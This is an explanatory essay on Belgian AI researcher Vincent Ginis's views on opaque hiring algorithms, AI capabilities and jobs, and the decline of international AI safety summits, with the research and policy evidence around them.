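# Vincent Ginis on the risks of AI and how society should respond

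## Who Vincent Ginis is and his case against hidden algorithmic decisions

Vincent Ginis is a professor of mathematics, physics and artificial intelligence at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-language university, and a visiting professor at Harvard University. Since about 2022 he has argued in the Flemish press that artificial intelligence (AI) is more capable than most people think and that society is not ready for it.

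He came to the subject from physics. His early work was on exotic materials and the control of light, and he has published in *Science* and *Nature Photonics*. The research database researchportal.be lists him as head of VUB's Data Analytics Laboratory since July 2018. He said in an interview with VUB that he chose to study large language models in 2020, when the field was still a niche. These are AI systems that learn to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions, write and program. His staff profile, VUB's *Vincent Ginis*, mentions his older interests in feedback loops in algorithms and in Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He returns to both in his opinion pieces.

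In 2026 the university gave him the Silvain Loccufier Prize, a career award for researchers who combine scientific excellence with social impact. In the announcement by VUB (2026) he said that "AI systems are becoming more powerful than we can test and control them", and that he wants to develop methods to measure what they can do and how they do it. In the interview he said that young academics are often told to optimise how they divide their time between research, teaching and public engagement. He found that advice constraining, went his own way, and is convinced his research benefited. He also saw some irony in the advice, since part of his research is about what goes wrong when people optimise an AI system for a single metric.

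The public record of his views is small and consists mainly of Dutch-language opinion pieces in newspapers such as *De Tijd* and *De Standaard*, several of which his laboratory has reposted on its website. VUB has published an English translation of at least one of them and a long interview in English, and he has appeared on a podcast. The wording of one column, *Kunstmatige intelligentie steelt en belooft ons creativiteit* ("Artificial intelligence steals and promises us creativity"), is weak evidence of what he thinks, because he revealed in its last sentence that he had written the whole piece with the help of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

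Ginis writes about both AI ethics and AI safety, which are divided in public debate about AI. AI ethics is the study and criticism of harms that AI systems do to people now, such as discrimination, opacity and concentrated power. AI safety is the study and politics of preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. His later columns are mostly about safety, but the article discussed next is about ethics.

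### The article in De Tijd

On 18 March 2022 the business daily *De Tijd* published an opinion piece by Ginis and Carmen Mazijn, a VUB researcher whose doctorate he co-supervised. The date comes from the page for VUB's *Explainable AI* project. It fits the opening of the piece, which mentions that day's events in the European AI Week, which ended on 18 March.

Mazijn and Ginis begin by noting that organisations now let algorithms decide who sees a discount, who gets a loan, an insurance policy, a job interview or a school place, and, in the most extreme cases, who leaves prison on parole. Organisations usually defend this by saying that automation lets them settle hundreds of cases with a few clicks, so people need only look at the shortlist, and that standardisation treats everyone alike, without the prejudices of a human decision-maker.

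Mazijn and Ginis grant that both defences have some value. On automation, they reply that nobody looks again at the people who don't make the shortlist, so nobody finds out which of them would have done well. They argue that with repeated use, these false negatives, suitable people whom the algorithm turned down, become a self-fulfilling prediction. Mazijn gave a related example when VUB presented her doctoral research in 2023. A police force uses AI to choose which streets to patrol, finds more offences there because more officers are looking, and feeds those offences back into the system. In hiring, by contrast, the evidence that would correct the algorithm is never produced.

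On standardisation, they argue that algorithms take too little account of context in complicated cases, and that the output doesn't show this because gaps and uncertainties in the input data have usually disappeared by the time a recommendation appears. They add that if one algorithm spreads widely, its bias can become dominant across society, whereas the errors of many separate human judges would tend to cancel out.

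Mazijn and Ginis think algorithms are also spreading for a third reason, which the organisations using them seldom mention. An algorithm lets an organisation avoid a difficult discussion, because hiding a decision behind an opaque system is easier than explaining it. In their example, a company has a model built to select candidates for job interviews. The model looks for patterns in a few data points and compares applicants with the people the company hired before. Often the developer cannot explain what the patterns are. So no one has to think about why some kinds of work experience count and others do not, and the selection may depend mostly on the applicant's name or sex.

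They name no organisation that adopted an algorithm for this reason, so their claim about motives rests on plausibility. But the effect doesn't require a bad motive, because a manager who buys a screening tool purely to save time also ends up with a decision that nobody in the company can explain.

The worry that errors confirm themselves applies to screening tools like the one in the *De Tijd* example, but not to every algorithm trained on biased data. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) contains a model of hiring in which the bias reverses. A prejudiced manager hires only exceptional people from the group he dislikes, partly because of qualities that the data do not record. Those few then perform very well, so an algorithm that learns to predict performance from past hires will rate the group highly, and the more prejudiced the manager was, the more it will favour the group. The tool in the *De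 Tijd* example instead looks for resemblance to earlier hires, so applicants from a group that the company rarely hired have few people to resemble.

### One shared error or many separate ones

When employers share one algorithm, its errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. That makes about 2,000 wrongful rejections, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. If they do, all ten reject the same 200 people, and the other 800 are never wrongly rejected. If they err independently, nearly nine in ten applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but the chance that all ten employers reject a given applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

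The argument in *De Tijd* holds even if human recruiters share prejudices and so do not err independently, as long as those prejudices are less uniform than software. Suppose one suitable applicant in ten has a surname that recruiters everywhere distrust. Recruiters wrongly reject these people 80% of the time and everyone else about 13% of the time, which keeps the average at 20%. About 1% of all suitable applicants are then rejected by all ten recruiters. That is about a hundred thousand times the share if recruiters erred independently, but only about a twentieth of the share that the single algorithm shuts out.

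When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an *algorithmic monoculture*. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that shared components make outcomes more uniform, so that the same people lose out everywhere. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested this hypothesis on real applicants. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. This resembles the screening model that Mazijn and Ginis had described.

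Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the decisions were independent, that rate would leave about 3% of four-time applicants with no recommendations, though this is a rough figure because some positions are stricter than others. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more precise baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the actual share was above it at every number of applications. One cause is that applicants may play the games only once in 330 days, so the same results are used for every employer they apply to in that period.

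For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company turned down closely matched the independent baseline. This is fairly good evidence against the objection about shared prejudice, since a prejudice common to all those companies should have raised that share. It is weaker evidence about human judgement in general, because some of the companies also used algorithms, probably from different vendors, and because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, which is the ordinary reason several employers might turn down the same person. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict success at work, so some of the 4% may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs.

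The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and no one was excluded entirely. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models. But if people applied somewhat more widely than they really did, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a different kind of doubt in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that employers have vacancies to fill, so if the first employer takes the top candidate on a shared list, the next one takes the runner-up. With three candidates and two jobs, one person ends up without work whether or not the employers share a ranking, and if the rankings are random, each candidate's risk is one in three in both cases. The invented example above assumed instead that every employer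 had a fixed pass mark, so the version with ten independent employers contained more job offers.

But Mazijn and Ginis feared that one bias would decide who loses; they had not predicted more unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan find no general answer to that concern. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group loses out, while using a mixture leaves every group a chance. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one ensures that no whole group is excluded, while a mixture can still exclude one by accident. The warning in *De Tijd* is therefore right only if the shared system has a serious bias that competing systems don't have, or have against different people.

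### Looking inside the model

Hedden and Raghavan also see an advantage in a shared algorithm, because discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking. The pymetrics study supports this, since no one could have 495 human recruiters all assess the same 939 applicants. It also shows how easily an inspection can miss a disparity. Researchers from pymetrics had pooled all jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American rules. Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately and found that 10.6% of positions had a gap for Black applicants that met the threshold. To meet it, a gap must be statistically significant and the group's success rate must be less than four-fifths of the most successful group's.

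Such checks examine only outcomes. Five months after the article in *De Tijd*, *LUCID* (Mazijn, Prunkl and colleagues, 2022), which Ginis co-wrote, proposed a way to examine how a model arrives at them. The method borrows inverse design, which Ginis had already used in optics, where one chooses a result and computes backwards to the input that produces it. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs fit the data, whereas LUCID keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. It starts from a random fictitious person and calculates the loss, a number for how far the model's prediction lies from the favourable outcome. It then moves each of the person's features a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing the input *x* with *x* − α∇ₓℓ, where ℓ is the loss and α sets the size of the step. After 200 steps, the fictitious person resembles the model's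 ideal candidate.

The researchers did this for 1,000 random starting points. Sex and race are evenly spread at the start, so an uneven spread at the end suggests a preference in the model.

They tried it on two small networks. One predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using a standard data set called UCI Adult. Sex, marital status and family relationship lost their even spread, but race did not. Conventional tests, which compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome, had flagged race as well, and Mazijn and colleagues present this as a disagreement between the two approaches. That contrast deserves little weight because the figures for race seem unreliable. In the August 2022 version, the five pairs of figures for race are identical to five of the six pairs for family relationship, which looks like a copying error. A favourable rate of 47.7% for white people,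 the large majority in that data set, is also incompatible with 24.7% for men and 8.0% for women. The other network predicted reoffending from COMPAS, an American data set on criminal defendants. LUCID found a preference for women and Asian people in that network, and the conventional tests broadly agreed.

The method can miss indirect discrimination because it uses random fictitious people, among whom a postcode carries no information about race. A model that ignores race but marks down certain postcodes would therefore leave race evenly spread and pass the test, even if it hurt one group badly in real life. LUCID also requires access to the model itself, though not to its training data, so an auditor could use it but a rejected applicant could not.

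### The demands and the law

Mazijn and Ginis write that they have nothing against efficient tools. They want people to ask of every algorithm that judges human beings whether it is really necessary, what it is for and whom it serves. The next question is which personal characteristics may count towards the decision, and they do not want the designers to settle that alone. They also hold that everyone has a right to a clear explanation of a decision, and that no one should be able to withhold it by pointing to a *black box*, a system whose route from input to decision even its designer sometimes cannot trace.

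European law already met part of that last demand. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened this right. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. That matters for hiring, where a recruiter may formally decide but rarely looks past the system's recommendation. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people must get an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that giving them only a formula is not enough.

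The new European rules that Mazijn and Ginis mentioned became the AI Act of 2024. For uses it classes as high-risk, the Act adds a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision. The systems that Bommasani and colleagues studied probably fall in that class. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which vendors and employers have to comply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, for hiring until December 2027 at the latest. That makes the older data protection law safer for a rejected applicant to rely on. The AI Act's right applies only after a decision, whereas the data protection law also requires an employer to explain the logic of a fully automated decision earlier, when it collects an applicant's data. Neither right gives applicants a say in whether an employer should use an algorithm at all,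 or in what the algorithm should take into account, which is the discussion Mazijn and Ginis accused organisations of avoiding.

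## His claim that AI already matches people at screen work, and what it means for jobs

About a month after the article on hidden decisions, Ginis published another piece in *De Tijd*, on what AI systems could do. Google had just presented PaLM, a language model that was unusually good at problems with several steps, and OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture. The column includes a puzzle that PaLM could solve. Trevor has driven to see the mountain with all the heads on it. What is the capital of the state directly east of where he is? Solving it requires recognising Mount Rushmore, placing it in South Dakota, going east to Minnesota and naming Saint Paul. Ginis then wrote that AI might take over creative work such as writing and design, that care and teaching would still need people, and that there was no need to panic.

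This column's last line revealed that it was written "with the help of" GPT-3. Its mild warning followed by some reassurance was what a language model was most likely to write about AI and jobs in 2022. The phrase "with the help of" doesn't specify how much Ginis steered the model or how many drafts he threw away, but he published the column under his name, so he presumably found nothing absurd in it. Its real argument was the demonstration itself, since readers who reached the end without suspicion had just seen that a machine could help produce a passable opinion piece.

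### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 he had more systematic evidence. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken wrote in *De Standaard* about Humanity's Last Exam, a test released the week before with questions from contributors including their research group at VUB. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had set it up with the company Scale AI. Models were getting nearly perfect scores on almost every existing test, and the questions might have appeared in their training data. The organisers therefore asked academics for questions with a single clear answer that was not on the internet or in a textbook. They offered up to thousands of dollars per question and kept some of the questions secret.

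Academics made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions, of which about 3,000 met the requirements. The organisers had selected questions that the models got wrong, so Ginis and his co-authors were right to be more impressed by the specialists' difficulty in writing them than by the models' low scores. They compare the experience to that of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a machine in 2016, and call it a reality check for sceptics who still dismiss these systems as hallucinating chatbots.

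The ratio of one in 23 overstates how hard it was to stump the models, though. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 13,000 of the attempts did so, and that the final version of the exam has 2,500 questions. So nearly one attempt in five beat the best AI of the time, and the organisers then rejected most of those for failing other requirements. One in five is still low for experts who were trying, sometimes for money, to beat the AI.

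Ginis and colleagues print one of the questions, which is to count the inconsistent subsets of four sentences: cats eat mice, dogs are strictly carnivores, mice are actually vegetables, and dogs are actually cats. There are 16 subsets, including the empty one. All four sentences together are inconsistent, because dogs, being cats, would eat mice, which are vegetables, and a strict carnivore does not eat vegetables. Removing any one sentence resolves the contradiction. For example, if mice are not vegetables, dogs can eat them and remain carnivores, and if dogs are not cats, only the cats eat vegetables. The answer should therefore be one. One could also argue for zero, since "cats eat mice" normally allows for exceptions and the dogs might be exceptions. The article gives no solution. The question is unusual for a test that the three describe as pitched at doctoral level or above, because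 it requires no specialist knowledge, only the discipline to ignore what one knows about mice.

The best model at the exam's launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%. The record may now be higher, because the leading companies have since released stronger models. Human experts score around 90%, but only in their own fields, whereas a model takes the whole exam. Even a model that scores 48% can probably answer more of it than any single person could.

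FutureHouse, a research laboratory, concluded that the answer key is wrong or misleading for about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. That is hard to reconcile with experts scoring 90% in those subjects. If FutureHouse is right, a model that scored much above 70% on those questions would be reproducing the key's mistakes.

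### Whether AGI has arrived

In his 2025 interview with VUB, Ginis went further and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. He defined AGI as AI that can do "any cognitive task behind a computer screen" at least as well as a human. Asked whether current systems qualify, he described them more loosely as systems that generalise across domains, use tools, reason and correct themselves. He said that "under that working definition, AGI has arrived" for knowledge-intensive work at a screen, but not for physical tasks.

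A system that meets the second definition could still do many things worse than an ordinary office worker, but it fails the first if people reliably beat it at even one screen task. Ginis moved between the two, saying that ChatGPT beats him at "virtually every" intellectual task and, a little later, that AGI "is coming". His claim was reasonable in 2025 under the looser definition and is stronger now, but his most alarming conclusions about work require something close to the strict one.

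His main evidence was emergent properties, which are abilities a model acquires without specific training for them. With more data and computing power, a language model starts to do arithmetic, or to work out where someone photographed a patch of grass. He described these gains as abrupt jumps. Some of the abruptness may come from how people measure performance. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and a model's accuracy on each step climbs steadily from 80% to 98%, its success rate on the whole problem goes from about 1% to 67%. The underlying progress is then more gradual than it looks, but people who are paid to solve the whole problem could still be affected abruptly.

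Ginis accuses sceptics of shrugging and naming something harder each time a model does what they had said it could not. He is surely right that people get used to things quickly. But there can be good reasons to abandon a test, mainly that a system passed it without having the ability it was supposed to measure. Ginis, with his interest in Goodhart's law, is well placed to see this. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. The fair procedure, which Ginis himself proposed, is to agree beforehand on what would count. Phan and colleagues did part of this by stating, when they published their exam, that a high score alone would not demonstrate AGI.

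Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, tried a similar definition a year later. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer tasks, and answered "almost". His definition compares AI with more skilled people than Ginis's does, but requires it to match them on fewer tasks. He told Fable to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, though he stopped before finding out whether it could run the company.

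He also had it rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game, and Fable detected neither problem until he complained. Self-correction is one of the abilities on Ginis's list. Fable could correct factual errors, since it had used other AI agents to check every word and fact, but it was much worse at detecting that the work was dull.

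Other failures are more basic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. Mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in an ordinary office. But counting mugs in a picture is a cognitive task at a screen, so failing at it counts against his claim on the strict definition.

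Small lapses also add up over a long job. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only 40% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them.

The most direct test of his claim comes from Epoch AI, a research group that gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong and colleagues report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models also fell short of Epoch's standard for staff.

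Eleven tasks from one small organisation is a narrow sample, and research is harder than much office work. Progress has also been quick. In an earlier attempt, a senior researcher at Epoch found that AI failed at all his tasks. Still, work that meets two-thirds of the requirements needs someone who can find and fix the other third. Similarly, in the case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

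### Tasks, people and bread

Ginis told VUB that earlier industrial revolutions automated tasks, whereas "AGI is about automating the person performing the task". He accepts that creative destruction has always ended well and that its shocks were local and temporary, but he doubts that the precedent still holds, presumably because displaced workers used to move to work that machines could not do. If a machine can do anything at a screen, it can also do the new office jobs that growth creates. That leaves jobs such as plumbing and nursing, which he considers safe for now.

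This argument requires AGI in the strict sense, and Ginis did not hold to it throughout the interview. He later said that AGI will automate "bundles of tasks" and leave people to understand the context, coordinate with others and take responsibility. This is close to the familiar account of automation, except that the bundles are bigger. He also said that many jobs are less cognitive than they seem. For example, his own students could watch a calculus course online, but they come to his class, partly for the human contact.

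His test for partial automation is whether demand can grow with output. A baker who can bake a hundred times more bread will not sell it all, because people can eat only so much. Journalists have some of the same problem, since readers' time is limited. Demand for other products, such as diagnostic tools, may keep growing for much longer.

Economists express the difference as price elasticity, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to a lower price. Suppose labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and prices fall in line with costs. If each worker's output rises by a factor *g*, sales rise by a factor of *g*^ε and the number of workers needed is multiplied by *g*^(ε−1). For the baker, *g* is 100. With an elasticity of 0.3, customers buy four times as much bread and the trade needs 4% of its bakers. With an elasticity of 1.2, sales rise about 250-fold and employment rises to two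 and a half times its original level.

Ginis thought it was still unclear whether software is like bread. But that test works only while the process still needs a person. Suppose a programming job involves nine hours of writing code and one hour of talking to the client. If AI takes over the nine hours, demand has to grow tenfold to keep everyone employed, which is imaginable for software. If it also takes over the tenth hour, no amount of demand will save the jobs. Ginis places his hope for programmers in that last hour, and expects them to become "strategic bridge-builders" between language models and the complicated organisations that want to use them.

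Ginis said that indicators, which he did not name, suggested AI would generate 90% of all code in 2025. A year later, this was true at least where people build AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. Those people still have jobs, but demand for software in their industry is enormous, so their experience is a poor guide to the job prospects of programmers at a Belgian insurer.

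The evidence on beginners is more worrying. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had not dropped. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain some of that. After allowing for shocks to whole firms, the researchers still found a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is well short of the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, a prediction that Ginis attributed to "pessimistic voices" and did not endorse.

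He also relayed a forecast by OpenAI's chief economist that American GDP could rise by 10% by the end of 2026, adding that this might be too high. As he reported it, the forecast is too vague to check properly. Before adjusting for inflation, the American economy has lately grown by about 5% a year, so 10% over two years would be unremarkable. After inflation, it usually grows by 2% or 3% a year, and it has not grown by 10% in any year since the Second World War. Official figures for the last quarter of 2026 will not appear until early 2027. But Hong and colleagues observed in October that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its list of benchmark victories, which makes a 10% rise after inflation seem unlikely.

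Ginis used the forecast to ask who would get the money, a question that does not depend on the exact figure. He wants the gains to reach society as a whole, including people who lose their jobs, and not only "a club of multi-billionaires". He noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favours a guaranteed minimum income, and said this debate "urgently needs to be held". He did not say how high the income should be or who should pay for it. Belgium already has a means-tested minimum, the *leefloon*, so the debate would have to be about something more generous or less conditional. The case for that is strongest if AI replaces whole workers. If it mostly removes entry-level jobs in certain careers, helping young people get started might do more for the same money. Either way, Belgium would find it hard to tax profits that end up with American companies.

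### Shallow use in Belgium

In March 2026 Ginis discussed in *De Standaard* how Belgians use AI. One in three employees uses it at work, slightly above the European average, but mostly to rewrite an email, summarise a text or look something up. To compare how demanding the tasks are in different countries, he used OpenAI figures on *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text that a model generates while working through a problem. Analysis, planning and programming take more of them than polishing a sentence. Belgium is below the European average on this measure, while users in Poland, Latvia, Lithuania, Greece and Spain give the models harder tasks.

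OpenAI has an interest in heavier use, and Ginis acknowledges that it may not be a neutral source. The measure has another weakness if it is an average per user. For example, two countries might have 100 workers each. In the first, 20 use AI, ten of them for hard problems. In the second, 35 use it, 12 of them for hard problems. The second country has more serious users but a lower average, because it also has many more casual ones. Belgium has above-average adoption, so it could be in that position.

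His explanation of why shallow use persists is more convincing than the ranking. People who see AI as a handy assistant give it small jobs, get small results and conclude there is no reason to change how they work, teach or invest. They never find out how the model would have done on the difficult task, which resembles the loop he and Mazijn had described in hiring.

He suggests breaking the loop by imagining that fifty intelligent assistants start work tomorrow, deciding which problems and safeguards to give them, and then trying it on something real. Epoch's results suggest that people who try this will often get a good part of the work done, but will need to know the subject well enough to find the faults. For someone without that knowledge, using AI only for emails may be sensible.

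He also cites Belgium's High Council for Employment, which found that 39% of workers feel they need better AI skills but only 14% had any AI training in the past year. At least a quarter of workers therefore felt the need but had no formal training. He wants the government to spend less on awareness campaigns and more on skills, and to measure what people use AI for instead of counting users. That would be an improvement, provided that nobody makes the number of reasoning tokens a target, since anyone can raise it by having a model reason at length for no useful purpose.

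Ginis has tried to get people at his own university, the VUB, to talk openly about how they use AI. In *Het Nieuwsblad*, he and Floriano Tori, a doctoral student, described five sessions in which students discussed ChatGPT and similar tools with speakers including a philosopher and a computer scientist. Ginis said that AI was everywhere in academic life but in a twilight zone, because people associated it with fraud and were shy of talking about it. He wanted students to learn to use it as a "critical friend". Tori thought that teachers should redesign assignments so that AI could not do them, for instance by adding an oral defence. In the 2025 interview Ginis was sceptical of ChatGPT-proof assignments, because he had seen ChatGPT become able to do them within months. The oral defence should stay effective for longer, because students still have to turn up and answer for themselves.

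## His warning that governments have stopped working on AI's dangers

Some months before he told VUB that AGI had arrived, Ginis accused governments of no longer working on AI's dangers. Political leaders, companies and researchers had met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023. In *De Standaard* that week, Ginis compared the summit to *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire in which astronomers discover a comet heading for Earth and politicians fail to stop it, partly because a businessman wants to mine it.

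His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI could cost millions of people their jobs, spread disinformation and manipulation on a scale that undermines democracy, and one day make decisions that people can neither understand nor control.
2. No country can solve such problems alone, so countries have to cooperate.
3. States now treat AI as a strategic asset and AI companies as national assets. They therefore compete, which means less transparency, less regulation and more deals behind closed doors.
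4. Scientists disagree about the dangers, so politicians can side with whichever camp suits them.
5. The result is a technology that is safe, in the short term, for the states that own it, and not for humanity.

He concludes that the first step is to say so openly, but he doesn't propose any further steps. In VUB's English version, he calls the threat real and adds that "the acceleration is dangerous, and the priorities are wrong".

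His sense of urgency comes partly from predictions by the heads of two companies that sell AI. According to Ginis, Sam Altman had reportedly told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive during his presidential term, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was predicting superintelligence by 2027 at the latest. Amodei was more cautious in his own statement on the summit, saying that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

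Some of these dangers need international cooperation more than others. If one country bans a dangerous system and another builds it anyway, the ban achieves little, so prevention needs an international agreement. But unemployment benefits, retraining and most taxes are national, so Belgium could prepare for job losses without waiting for the United States or China.

The step about divided scientists is weaker. Ginis describes four camps: those who fear misuse by criminals and authoritarian regimes, those who expect the real trouble to start once AI can act autonomously, those who fear AI that is too intelligent, and sceptics, who in his view underestimate current models. Only the sceptics contradict the rest. A minister who believed any one of the three warnings would have a reason to act, so the disagreement better explains why governments have different priorities than why they do nothing.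 It also spoils the comparison with the film, in which the astronomers who do the calculation agree about the comet. And the largest policy change between the British and French summits was in the United States, where it followed an election, not a scientific dispute.

### What the summits produced

Ginis remembered the British summit as a discussion of fundamental risks. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They accepted no binding obligations. But Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced AI, and several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The participants also supported a scientific report on the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. At a summit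 in Seoul the following year, 16 companies promised that before the Paris summit they would publish their plans for handling severe risks.

The French organisers of the AI Action Summit wanted a wider agenda. They wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and that people across the world wanted a say in AI's design and governance rather than to be passive consumers of it. They promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" and a week of tangible action. A good argument for this is that most countries build no frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), so a summit about the dangers of those models gives their governments little to decide, whereas energy use, jobs and access to AI concern all of them. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*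 that the working group they co-chaired, made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, had also spent seven months looking for consensus on governance.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, Belgium and the EU, signed the final declaration. The signatories announced a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Separately, 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, joined a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

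So "zero concrete action" is wrong if Ginis meant it literally. Some of these measures, such as the observatories for jobs, concern dangers on his own list. The signatories also promised in the declaration to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to these risks but objected that no concrete measures followed. On loss of control, Ginis was nearly right. The signatories praised the earlier summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there, but added none of their own. Several companies published safety plans, some in the week of the summit, but they had promised these at the previous meeting, in Seoul.

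The funding announcements support his view that priorities had changed. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France, and the European Commission presented a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The new foundation for public-interest AI started with $400 million, less than half a percent of the French figure. None of this money was mainly for research into keeping advanced AI under control.

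He also said that there was no consensus. The United States and Britain refused to sign, which matters more than the 60 signatures the declaration did get, because some of the leading laboratories are in those two countries. Vice-President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech, quoted in Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Britain's objection was nearly the opposite. A government spokesperson complained that the declaration had too little practical content on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. But within days Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits Ginis's complaint that governments had begun to think about national security instead of risks to humanity.

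The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused even less on danger. It drew 300,000 people, and Brookings called it more of a trade show than a policy conference. TIME made a similar criticism of both the New Delhi and Paris summits, close to what Ginis had meant by "lots of PR". This time the United States signed the declaration, as did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, and found no concrete commitments in the text. The lack of commitments probably made it easier for the United States to sign, since its representative, Michael Kratsios, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

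Work on safety did continue around the summit. Bengio presented a new edition of the scientific report in New Delhi, and an international network of government institutes for AI safety still meets. The United Nations scheduled its first global forum on AI for July 2026, and Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. These are mostly ways to share knowledge, which governments are free to ignore.

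### Whether rivals can cooperate

Ginis writes that geopolitical risks are by definition about competition. That is true of the race to have the best AI, since only one country can be ahead, but not of accidents. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese payment system by mistake, both governments would want Beijing to find out quickly that it was not an attack.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name therefore does not mean that the talks are only about AI that far exceeds people. In November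 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

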